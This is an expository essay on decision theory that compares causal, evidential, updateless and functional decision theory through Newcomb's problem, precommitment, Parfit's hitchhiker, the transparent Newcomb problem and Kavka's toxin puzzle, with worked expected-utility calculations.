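# Causal decision theory, precommitment and Newcomb's problem, compared with evidential, updateless and functional decision theory

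## Newcomb's problem and the terms of the dispute

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Most of it rests on the advice to weight each option's possible outcomes by how likely they are and take the option with the best average. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a version of this advice that judges an option only by what it would bring about. For most choices this restriction makes no difference, but it makes a large difference when somebody has predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, where people who follow CDT usually leave with a thousand dollars, while people who ignore it usually leave with a million.

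If offered the chance before the prediction, a CDT agent would often pay to be prevented from later doing what CDT recommends. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the theory is wrong, while others think it shows only that predictors sometimes reward people for choosing badly.

### Some vocabulary

An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, given what she then knows, such as a student staying in tonight to study. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, such as "if there is an exam this week I stay in, and otherwise I go out". A policy can be good to have and still call for an act that looks bad on a particular occasion, and much of the later argument is about what to do on such occasions.

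A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability. If the student is 90% confident that she will pass, supposing she studies, her credence in passing on that supposition is 0.9.

The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, where utility is a number measuring how much the agent wants an outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz works through the student's case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook on rational choice. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of −8, because she has also lost the evening. If she goes out, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. Her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of going out is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying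 has a slightly higher expected utility, so she should study.

One option *dominates* another when it is better in every state of the world that is held fixed. Dominance reasoning is appealing because it needs no probabilities. Suppose two insurers offer a homeowner identical cover and one charges $50 less. The cheaper contract is better whether or not the house burns down, so she can choose it without knowing how likely a fire is.

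Dominance reasoning also goes wrong easily. The student might reason that she should go out because she is better off having gone out whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). But whether she passes depends on whether she studies, so she cannot hold the result fixed while she compares the two evenings. Everyone in the dispute accepts this diagnosis and agrees that dominance reasoning is sound only when the states are independent of the acts, but they disagree about what "independent" has to mean.

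*Precommitment* is an earlier step that makes a later act certain, or attaches a heavy penalty to avoiding it. For example, a student who plans to stay in but expects her resolve to fail at nine o'clock might give her car keys to a flatmate at six. Only resolving to stay in would not count, since she could break the resolution at nine without penalty.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps what is in the boxes she takes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both.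 She knows all of this, but she doesn't know which forecast the predictor made. Assume that she cares only about getting as much money as possible, and that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both.

Later versions added the 99% figure for convenience. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick gives no figure, only the player's "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and that both of his boxes are opaque. Adding the figure and making one box transparent don't change the structure of the problem. Nozick also kept the player from evading prediction by tossing a coin, because the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects a coin toss.

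The money is already in the closed box or it isn't. There is no trapdoor, and the choice has no influence on the past. The predictor's only unusual ability is to forecast what people will do. The possible payoffs are these:

| | The predictor forecast one box | The predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two calculations

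The first calculation uses the player's credences conditional on each act. If she takes one box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it, so her credence that the million is there should be 0.99. If she takes both, the predictor has very probably foreseen that too, and her credence in the million should be 0.01. Treating utility as proportional to money:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
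- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

On these figures one-boxing is better by $979,000.

The second calculation holds the contents of the closed box fixed. Let *q* be the player's credence, before she chooses, that the million is there. Nothing she does now can put money in or take it out, so the same *q* goes into both lines:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

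Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of *q*. This is dominance again, since each figure in the bottom row of the table is $1,000 higher than the one above it.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the amount the player should expect to have on learning that she has taken one box or two, and the second gives how much taking the extra box changes the amount she ends up with. The two usually agree, because an act is usually evidence for the things it causes and for little else that matters. Here the act is strong evidence about something it does not cause, and a decision with this feature is called a *Newcomblike problem*.

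It is tempting to think that a more careful description of the situation would show one calculation to be a blunder like the student's. Schmidtz and Wright show why this is hard to do, by drawing the table a second way:

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The choices and payoffs are the same as before, but now neither row is better in both columns, so dominance reasoning doesn't apply. With a 99% probability on the left-hand column, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

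Which table the player should use depends on whether the columns must be evidentially or causally independent of her act. In the second table, they are evidentially independent, because her credence that the predictor is right is 0.99 whichever option she takes. They are not causally independent, because once the forecast is made, her choice determines whether it is right. In the first table, the columns are causally independent of her act, since it has no influence on the forecast, but they are not evidentially independent, since her act is excellent evidence about the forecast. Schwarz presents the choice between these standards as the point where the two oldest theories in the dispute diverge, with evidential decision theory requiring evidential independence and CDT requiring causal independence.

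Many readers who wrote to Scientific American about the problem objected that the dominance argument assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, when the probability that the box contains the million depends on the choice (Scientific American 1974). They were right about the probabilities, but this may not damage the argument for two-boxing. On Nozick's view, as Schmidtz and Wright describe it, a probabilistic link between act and state is irrelevant unless the act influences the state. A one-boxer will reply that this assumes the answer, which it does unless the two-boxer has an independent reason for caring about influence in particular.

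### How good the predictor has to be

People sometimes dismiss the problem on the ground that no one could predict human choices almost perfectly. But the conflict between the two calculations does not need anything like perfection. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever option the player takes, the conditional calculation gives

- one box: *p* × $1,000,000;
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000.

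The two are equal when *p* × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. Above an accuracy of 50.05%, the conditional calculation favours one box.

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A friend who guesses the player's choice slightly better than a coin toss is a good enough predictor. The threshold is this low because the visible prize is so small compared with the hidden one. With $500,000 in the open box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The second calculation favors the same choice in every row of the table, and would do so even with a perfect predictor.

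"Right 99% of the time" is ambiguous, however. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody in a town where 99% of people one-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but the closed box is always full, so taking one box is no evidence of anything, and both calculations favour taking two. The conditional calculation depends on the gap between two credences: that the million is there if the player takes one box, and that it is there if she takes both. It favours one-boxing when this gap exceeds $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.001. Isaac Levi made a similar point in 1975. As Schmidtz and Wright report it, the probability of an act given its forecast can differ from the probability of the forecast given the act, and the calculation uses the second. The statement of the problem above therefore gives the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers.

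### A less exotic case

Newcomb's problem is hypothetical, but the same structure may appear in ordinary life wherever two people think alike. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two partners in separate rooms. In Schwarz's version, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. A prisoner who cares only about her own sentence does better to confess whatever her partner does, because confessing saves her three years if he confesses and one year if he doesn't.

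Suppose she is 80% confident that her partner, who is much like her, will do whatever she does. Conditional on confessing, she should expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 years. Conditional on silence, she should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. The conditional calculation favours silence, while the calculation that holds her partner's choice fixed favours confession, so the two disagree as they did with the boxes. The similarity has to be stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, since the conditional calculation favours silence only when her confidence that their choices will match exceeds two thirds. Siblings or close colleagues might still reasonably be more confident than that about one another.

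### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Academic philosophers were still split in 2020, when the most recent PhilPapers survey polled them. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). Another 714, or 40% of all respondents, skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it.

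The figures are good evidence that neither answer is a fringe position, but they give little reason to think one is correct rather than the other. A lead of eight percentage points, with almost a third of those answering in neither camp, would be weak grounds for deferring to the majority even if majorities were usually right about such things. Respondents also said only which choice they favoured, not why. Someone can take both boxes while rejecting CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes philosophers who accept two-boxing but look for principles that yield it without mentioning causes. One-boxers can also have different reasons for their choice, since at least three theories support it.

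### The theories

Under causal decision theory, the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, so she should take both boxes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. That act is taking one box, since learning she had done so would make a million almost certain. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should choose the policy that is best by the beliefs she held before observing anything about her situation, and then follow it given what she now observes. She should take one box because a policy of one-boxing gets the closed box filled. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or modelled. She should therefore take one box, assuming the predictor's forecast came from a model of that procedure.

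EDT, UDT and FDT thus agree about Newcomb's problem, but for largely different reasons. EDT disagrees with the other two when the player can see into both boxes before choosing. It also disagrees with FDT when a gene links the act to the bad outcome and no one has modelled the agent's reasoning.

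## The case for causal decision theory

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, but "if" has more than one meaning. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz illustrates the difference with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes this *indicatively* adds it to what she already believes, including that Hitler never used such a weapon, and infers that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Someone who supposes it *subjunctively* asks what would have happened if the German nuclear programme had succeeded, and probably concludes that Hitler would have used the bomb.

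The difference can affect a choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for one-dollar bills. But if she were to take the $1 in her actual situation, she would be $99 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares reject CDT, but they agree with its defenders that she should decide by asking what would happen if she took each bill. EDT relies on the indicative supposition, and the versions of CDT are different ways of making the subjunctive one precise.

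### Gibbard and Harper's conditionals

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, start from the thought that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Their rule weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional:

U(*A*) = sum over outcomes *O* of P(if I did *A*, *O* would result) × V(*O*)

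Here V(*O*) is how much the agent wants the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker had suggested the idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, to make expected utility agree with dominance in Newcomb's problem. The player can't affect the forecast, so to her "if I took one box, I would get a million" and "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000" are each exactly as probable as the closed box being full.

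This depends on how she understands the conditionals. Suppose she faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. She might think, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be a millionaire." Or she might think, "The box was empty, so if I had taken only that one, I would have nothing." Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear both thoughts as true. CDT requires the second reading, on which she holds everything fixed except her choice and whatever it influences. Ordinary English allows both readings, so a causal theorist still has to explain why the second is the right one for making decisions. Gallow's explanation is that it tracks what the agent controls.

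Controlling an outcome differs slightly from causing it. Gallow discusses a case, due to Brian Hedden, in which someone wants a window broken and sees that another person's rock is about to break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Throwing would cause what she wants, but she has no reason to throw, because the window will break anyway. CDT gets this right, since it compares what would happen if she threw with what would happen if she didn't. The slogan that an agent should choose the act with the best effects is therefore slightly imprecise, though harmless in most cases.

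Gibbard and Harper's rule also assumes that each act would have a definite outcome, which may be false when chance is involved. Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is not true that the coin would land heads if the agent took the bet, and not true that it would land tails. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and the rule ranks it no worse than declining, even though the agent would certainly lose at least $99.

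### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis (1981) avoided the difficulty by moving the causal information into the states. A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete account of which things that matter to the agent her present choice would affect, and how. It can specify chances as well as definite outcomes, such as "if I took this bet, I would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100". The bet is then worth −$99.50, as it should be. Lewis's formula is

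U(*A*) = sum over *K* of C(*K*) × V(*A* and *K*)

where *K* ranges over the dependency hypotheses, C(*K*) is the agent's credence in each, and V(*A* and *K*) is how good she expects things to be if she does *A* and *K* is true.

EDT's formula differs only in how it weights each hypothesis *K*. Lewis uses the agent's unconditional credence in *K*, while EDT uses C(*K* given *A*), her credence in *K* conditional on her performing the act *A*. This difference is why the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem.

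In Newcomb's problem the player has two dependency hypotheses to consider, since the closed box is either full or empty. If *q* is again her credence that it is full, Lewis's formula gives

- U(one box) = *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0
- U(both boxes) = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000
- U(both boxes) − U(one box) = *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = $1,000

The same weights apply to both acts, so *q* cancels. Lewis's formula gives two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage as before, whatever the player believes about the box.

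The two-boxer can still be realistic about her prospects. If she is confident that she will take both boxes, and knows that the predictor is 99% accurate, her *q* should be about 0.01. She then expects to leave with $11,000, as the evidentialist does for two-boxing. But she thinks taking one box would get her an expected $10,000, while the evidentialist puts it at $990,000. If she had instead been confident of taking one box, her *q* would be about 0.99, and she would value one box at $990,000 and both at $991,000. Her credence can change a lot as she deliberates without changing the ranking, although in some other problems such shifts do change it.

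The formula works only if the states are dependency hypotheses, which do not depend causally on the player's act. "The predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" do depend on it, and if she uses them as her states, the formula gives the evidential answer. Gibbard and Harper's rule needs no special restriction on the states. "If I took both boxes, the predictor would be right" is true exactly when the box is empty, so it has probability 1 − *q*, and taking both boxes again comes out $1,000 ahead.

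Brian Skyrms and James Joyce developed further versions. Skyrms distrusted counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, so he defined states as full specifications of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. In Newcomb's problem, these states specify the contents of the box. Joyce (1999) used possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In a procedure called *imaging*, the agent supposes an act by moving the probability of each world where she doesn't perform it to nearby worlds where she does. Causal relations determine which worlds count as nearby. Joyce's version is more general partly because even the chances may be indefinite. He asks for the chance that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist, and answers that the facts don't settle one. Gallow proves that the main versions agree given certain assumptions about what is definite and what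 the agent knows. Lewis thought the differences were "small matters", and he was right about Newcomb's problem, since all of these versions favour taking both boxes.

### Intervening on a graph

A more recent formulation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. The agent represents the situation as variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the player's predisposition to both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines what is in the closed box, and those contents and her act together determine her payoff.

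To evaluate an act, she performs an *intervention*, written do(ACT = *a*). She sets the act by hand, ignoring whatever would normally have produced it, and then recalculates only the variables downstream. Under do(ACT = one box), the payoff changes, but the predisposition, the forecast and the box keep the probabilities they had. Ordinary conditioning works differently, because learning that she took one box tells her something about her predisposition, and this in turn changes her credence about the forecast and the box. CDT then has her choose the act that maximises

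E[V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*]

which is the expected value of the outcome after she has updated on her observations *x* and intervened on her act. With nothing to observe, this gives the same two expressions in *q* as Lewis's formula.

The graph gives CDT a step-by-step procedure, and Pearl has an account of how to infer such graphs from observation and experiment. But the graph doesn't provide a new reason for two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it yields that verdict only because it makes the act causally independent of the forecast, so any other formalism with that feature will agree. Someone who believed that her choice changed the earlier forecast would draw an arrow from the choice to the forecast, and under CDT she should then take only one box.

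### Dominance and the rivals' versions of it

Lewis's formula gives each dependency hypothesis the same weight whichever act is being evaluated, so an act that is better than another under every hypothesis must have a higher expected utility. Dominance among causally independent states is therefore not really a separate argument for anyone who already accepts these weights. A one-boxer who rejects them can ask why she should compare the acts while holding those particular states fixed.

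Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so dominance isn't a neutral test between theories. Two-boxing dominates if the player imagines her act changing while the forecast stays the same. They think this is a bad thing to imagine when the forecast comes from an accurate model of her reasoning. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator, asked to add 6288 and 1048, displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336, which ignores why the calculator displays what it does. If the player instead holds fixed the reliable match between forecast and act, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. EDT can also have its own notion of dominance, on which one act "dominates" another when its conditional expected utility is higher.

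I think this succeeds against anyone who presents dominance as a proof of CDT from premises everybody shares. But the rival versions lack much of what made dominance attractive. An agent can normally use dominance without probabilities, whereas comparing conditional expected utilities requires them. And if the predictor sometimes errs, one-boxing isn't better in every state. It is better by $999,000 if we hold fixed that the forecast is right, but two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if we hold fixed that the forecast is wrong. The one-boxer has to weigh these possibilities against each other, while the causal theorist can rank the acts without knowing how reliable the predictor is.

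The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, rejects the view that a perfect predictor reduces the choice to one between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Even someone who takes one box and is certain to get the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. This is correct if "would have" is read causally, but one-boxers dispute that reading.

Some two-boxers prefer not to rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle has counterexamples. They defend two-boxing with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. Andrew Bacon (2022) also argues for CDT from actual value, by showing that only CDT maximises its expectation.

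### The friend who knows what is in the box

An argument that Nozick noticed in 1969 also relies on the idea of actual value. In Schwarz's telling, the player has a friend who helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal secretly which choice would be better for the player. If the closed box is empty, the friend will signal "both", because $1,000 is better than nothing. If it is full, the friend will still signal "both", because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The player knows this beforehand, so she can follow the advice without looking for the signal, even if the friend doesn't exist.

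People usually have to act without knowing which option is best given all the facts. In Schwarz's example, a rescuer doesn't know which of two shafts some miners are in. It would be best to block the miners' shaft, but given what the rescuer knows, it may be wiser to block neither. So it can be rational to choose an option that one knows is not the best. Newcomb's problem is different because the player knows which option is best given the facts, yet EDT recommends the other one.

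The argument therefore depends on the principle that an agent who knows which option is best in light of all the facts should take it. This principle seems to me harder to reject than dominance, since deferring to a better-informed adviser is sensible in many other cases. It also has some force against the evidentialist on her own terms. Once she learned what was in the closed box, taking only that box would no longer be evidence about its contents, and EDT would recommend taking both. So she expects to agree with the friend once she knows what the friend knows.

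One odd result, which Skyrms pointed out in 1982, is that EDT can recommend paying to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the player pays $100,000, and is 99% accurate whether she pays or not. If she pays, she will take one box and can expect $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. If she refuses, she will see the contents and take both boxes. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so she can expect only $11,000, and EDT recommends paying. Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that only CDT respects the value of information, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never expect to lose by learning something either. If they are right, this is a problem for EDT and not for one-boxing in general.

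A one-boxer can still object that the friend works out her advice by holding the contents of the boxes fixed. The player learns from her signal which act yields more given those contents, but this is no use to someone who thinks the choice should depend on which act usually goes with a full box. The one-boxer can also point out that players who take the friend's advice tend to leave with $1,000. Lewis replied that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational.

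### Good news and good effects

The best-known complaint about EDT is that it can favour an act that would be good news over one that would bring about a better result. Gibbard and Harper distinguish an act's *value*, or how welcome it would be to learn that one had done it, from its *utility*, or how well it would serve one's goals. One-boxing has the higher value because it is a sign that the box is full, but it does not cause the box to be full. Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news".

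The complaint is easy to overstate, because a one-boxer needn't care about the news for its own sake. She wants the million, and she treats the news value of an act as a measure of how much she should expect to have if she performs it. To show that this is the wrong measure, the causal theorist must also claim that only the difference an act would make counts in its favour. Most people probably accept this in ordinary cases, but the two measures agree in those cases.

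CDT also has disadvantages. Schwarz observes that, on a standard account of utility, an act's evidential expected utility is how desirable the act is. Causal theorists must therefore say that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one, which sounds wrong. CDT also requires a notion of causal influence, while EDT needs only conditional credences. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy because of its misleading associations. Pearl's causal graphs make that worry less pressing, but a player must still decide where to draw the arrows.

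### One account of value, two standpoints

Joyce holds that decision theories share an account of value and differ about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Two players might care only about money, agree that the predictor is 99% accurate, and each have a credence of 0.5 that the closed box is full. If we ask them how likely it is to be full on the supposition that they take only that box, the evidentialist answers 0.99 and the causal theorist answers 0.5. They want the same thing and have the same beliefs about the situation, but they suppose the act differently.

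Joyce supports this view with a *representation theorem*, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will rank acts by some form of expected utility. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent should adjust her credences when she supposes that she performs an act. Conditioning on the act gives EDT and imaging gives CDT (Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT fits as well), so the theorem can't show that the player should take both boxes. Joyce prefers CDT because he thinks deciding fundamentally means asking what would happen if one performed each act. But a two-boxer who thinks "if I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also asking what would have happened. Joyce's reason supports two-boxing only if the player should hold fixed whatever her act does not causally influence.

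## Why a causal agent pays to be bound but will not keep an unbound plan

What an agent can influence depends on when she acts. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast on Monday and the player chooses on Friday. Taking one box on Friday can't affect the forecast, but something she does on the Sunday before might. So a CDT agent can have good reason on Sunday to arrange to take one box, but no good reason on Friday to take only one, even though she wants the same money and follows the same theory on both days.

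### Two parts of one advantage

Suppose the player learns on Sunday that she will face Newcomb's problem that week. The predictor will scan her brain on Monday and either fill the closed box or leave it empty on Tuesday. She will choose on Friday. A lawyer offers her a contract that would cost her everything she owns if she took both boxes, which guarantees that she won't. How much is the contract worth to her?

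Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Let *B* be the prize that may be in the closed box, and *c* the visible sum that a one-boxer leaves behind. As before, a one-boxer can expect *rB* and a two-boxer (1 − *r*)*B* + *c*. The difference is

*rB* − (1 − *r*)*B* − *c* = (2*r* − 1)*B* − *c*

The term (2*r* − 1)*B* is the expected gain from the prediction, since being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box from 1 − *r* to *r*. The act of one-boxing contributes −*c* because the agent doesn't take the visible money. With *r* = 0.99 and the usual prizes, the prediction contributes 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 and the act contributes −$1,000, for a total of $979,000.

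Signing the contract on Sunday guarantees that she will leave the $1,000 and changes what the scan will find. A CDT agent who would otherwise take both boxes should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. By Friday she can no longer affect the forecast, so leaving the $1,000 would only make her $1,000 poorer.

| Step | Effect through the prediction | Effect through the act | Value to a CDT agent |
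|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract on Sunday | +$980,000 | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| Sign it on Wednesday | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Take one box on Friday, with no contract | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

If she did sign on Sunday, then from Monday evening she would pay up to $1,000 for a way out of the contract.

The total of $979,000 is also the margin by which one-boxing wins in the evidential calculation. An evidentialist calculates this figure on Friday by treating her choice as evidence about what is in the box, while the causal theorist calculates it on Sunday by treating the contract as a cause of the box being full. The evidentialist does not need the lawyer, because she expects to take one box anyway.

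The contract is worth signing only before the predictor collects its information, which may happen well before it fills the box. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into two stages at the point when the information is collected. In the first stage, the player can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and he advises her to commit to one-boxing. In the second, he advises her to take both boxes. A player who signs on Monday night, after the scan but before the money goes in, has signed too late unless the predictor checks again.

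Most familiar precommitments, like the student's handing over her car keys, guard against a change of heart. The CDT agent's wants don't change between Sunday and Friday, and she needn't learn anything surprising in between. *Dynamic inconsistency* means preferring a plan beforehand and later rejecting one of its steps, with no change in what one values. A causal theorist may dislike the name, because the agent compares a contract with no contract on Sunday, but one box with two on Friday. By CDT's standards, both comparisons are correct and she will be right to want both boxes on Friday. Still, she would pay a large sum on Sunday to stop herself from taking them.

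This is different from expecting to regret the choice. After taking both boxes, she won't wish she had taken one, since that would have left her with $1,000 less, though she may wish she had met the lawyer in time. Arntzenius (2007) proposes in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that standard CDT meets this condition while standard EDT doesn't.

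### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure but no boxes. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Living is worth $1,000,000 to her, and being left behind is worth zero. Assume also that she cares only about her life and her money, and that she knows herself well enough to foresee what she will do in the city.

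If she is bound to pay, she can truthfully say that she will. The driver believes her 99% of the time, and she then has her life less the fare:

0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

If she is unbound and unwilling to pay, she gets a ride only when the driver mistakes her lie for the truth:

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Being bound is worth $979,010 more than being unbound. This is $10 more than the contract was worth in Newcomb's problem. The hitchhiker pays the $1,000 only if she gets the ride, so the policy's expected cost is $990 instead of $1,000.

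A CDT agent in the desert would therefore want to bind herself. If her phone had enough charge to send her bank an irrevocable order to pay the driver on arrival, she should send it, even for an enormous fee, because the order would influence what the driver concludes about her, and so whether she lives.

Now suppose that she had no phone, and that the driver, making one of her rare mistakes, took her to the city anyway. At the cash machine, she will be alive whether or not she pays, but paying will leave her $1,000 poorer. CDT therefore recommends keeping the money. She might agree that people who pay tend to survive and people who don't tend to die, but nothing she does now can affect whether she survived. The evidentialist also keeps the money, because she already knows that she got out of the desert, and paying would be evidence only that she had lost $1,000.

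Both of them could predict this in the desert, so neither could honestly promise to pay, and the driver would usually have left them there. A CDT agent with less self-knowledge might do better. A lie detector picks up what a person believes about herself, so an agent who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay would probably get the ride and then keep the $1,000. CDT would even recommend taking a pill that caused this false belief, if one were available.

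Most people think the hitchhiker should pay, but some of their reasons don't count against CDT. They may think that she owes something to the person who saved her life, or that she should keep her word. A CDT agent who would be bothered more by breaking her promise than by losing $1,000 will pay in the city. She knows this in the desert, so she gets her ride without needing to be bound. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post whose comments discuss this issue, Schwarz wonders how far the arguments against the older theories depend on treating people as if they cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity and reputation. These concerns make the problem less common but don't remove it, because an agent could lack them. Under CDT, such an agent should acquire a conscience in the desert if she can, but if she reaches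 the city without one, she should not pay.

### Two full boxes

The *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the usual prizes, but the player can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. If the second box is empty, she can take the $1,000.

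Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing the million. If she would take only the million, she can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

where the $10 comes from the occasions when the predictor misjudges her and she finds the second box empty. If she would take both, she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

But once she is looking at two full boxes, taking both gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both, as it did when she couldn't see inside. EDT now does too, because her choice can't give her evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. The only remaining reason to leave the $1,000 is the value of a policy of leaving it. Defenders of FDT think that this reason is enough.

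Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker's problem over again, and the figures match very closely:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for those expected to give up $1,000 | A ride, worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in the second box |
| What the agent knows when she chooses | She is safe in the city | Both boxes are full |
| What she can give up | The fare | The money in the first box |
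| Expected result if she would give it up | $989,010 | $990,010 |
| Expected result if she wouldn't | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Difference | $979,010 | $979,010 |

Each expected result in the right-hand column is $1,000 higher because the player with the boxes can take $1,000 regardless of what the predictor has done.

Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people focus on the visible money in the case with the boxes and on the threat of death in the hitchhiker's case. They add that refusing to pay the driver looks like a betrayal, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That may be too quick, because if people would pay out of a sense that they owe the driver something, their answers are consistent, since nobody owes a predictor anything. The intuition that the hitchhiker should pay would then give less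 support to taking only one box than it first seems to.

### The toxin puzzle

The hitchhiker and the player could both solve their problem with a good enough contract. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which contracts are forbidden. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that she fully trusts will check for the intention. If she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind.

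Winning the money is harder than it sounds. She can't plan to intend to drink and then change her mind after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Her son suggests that she give herself a strong reason to drink, for instance by signing away all her assets to the political party she likes least if she doesn't, or by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms rule this out, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. The mother then remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that previous winners were the ones who drank. But she is the first person to receive the offer, so she has no evidence that drinking and winning are linked. By midnight she is gritting her teeth and repeating that she will drink the toxin.

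The two-part calculation applies here too. Suppose avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to her. Since the scanner is perfect, *r* = 1, and becoming someone who intends to drink and does so is worth $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000. By the afternoon the first part is already settled, so drinking would only lose her $10,000. She can foresee this before midnight, so she can't form the intention.

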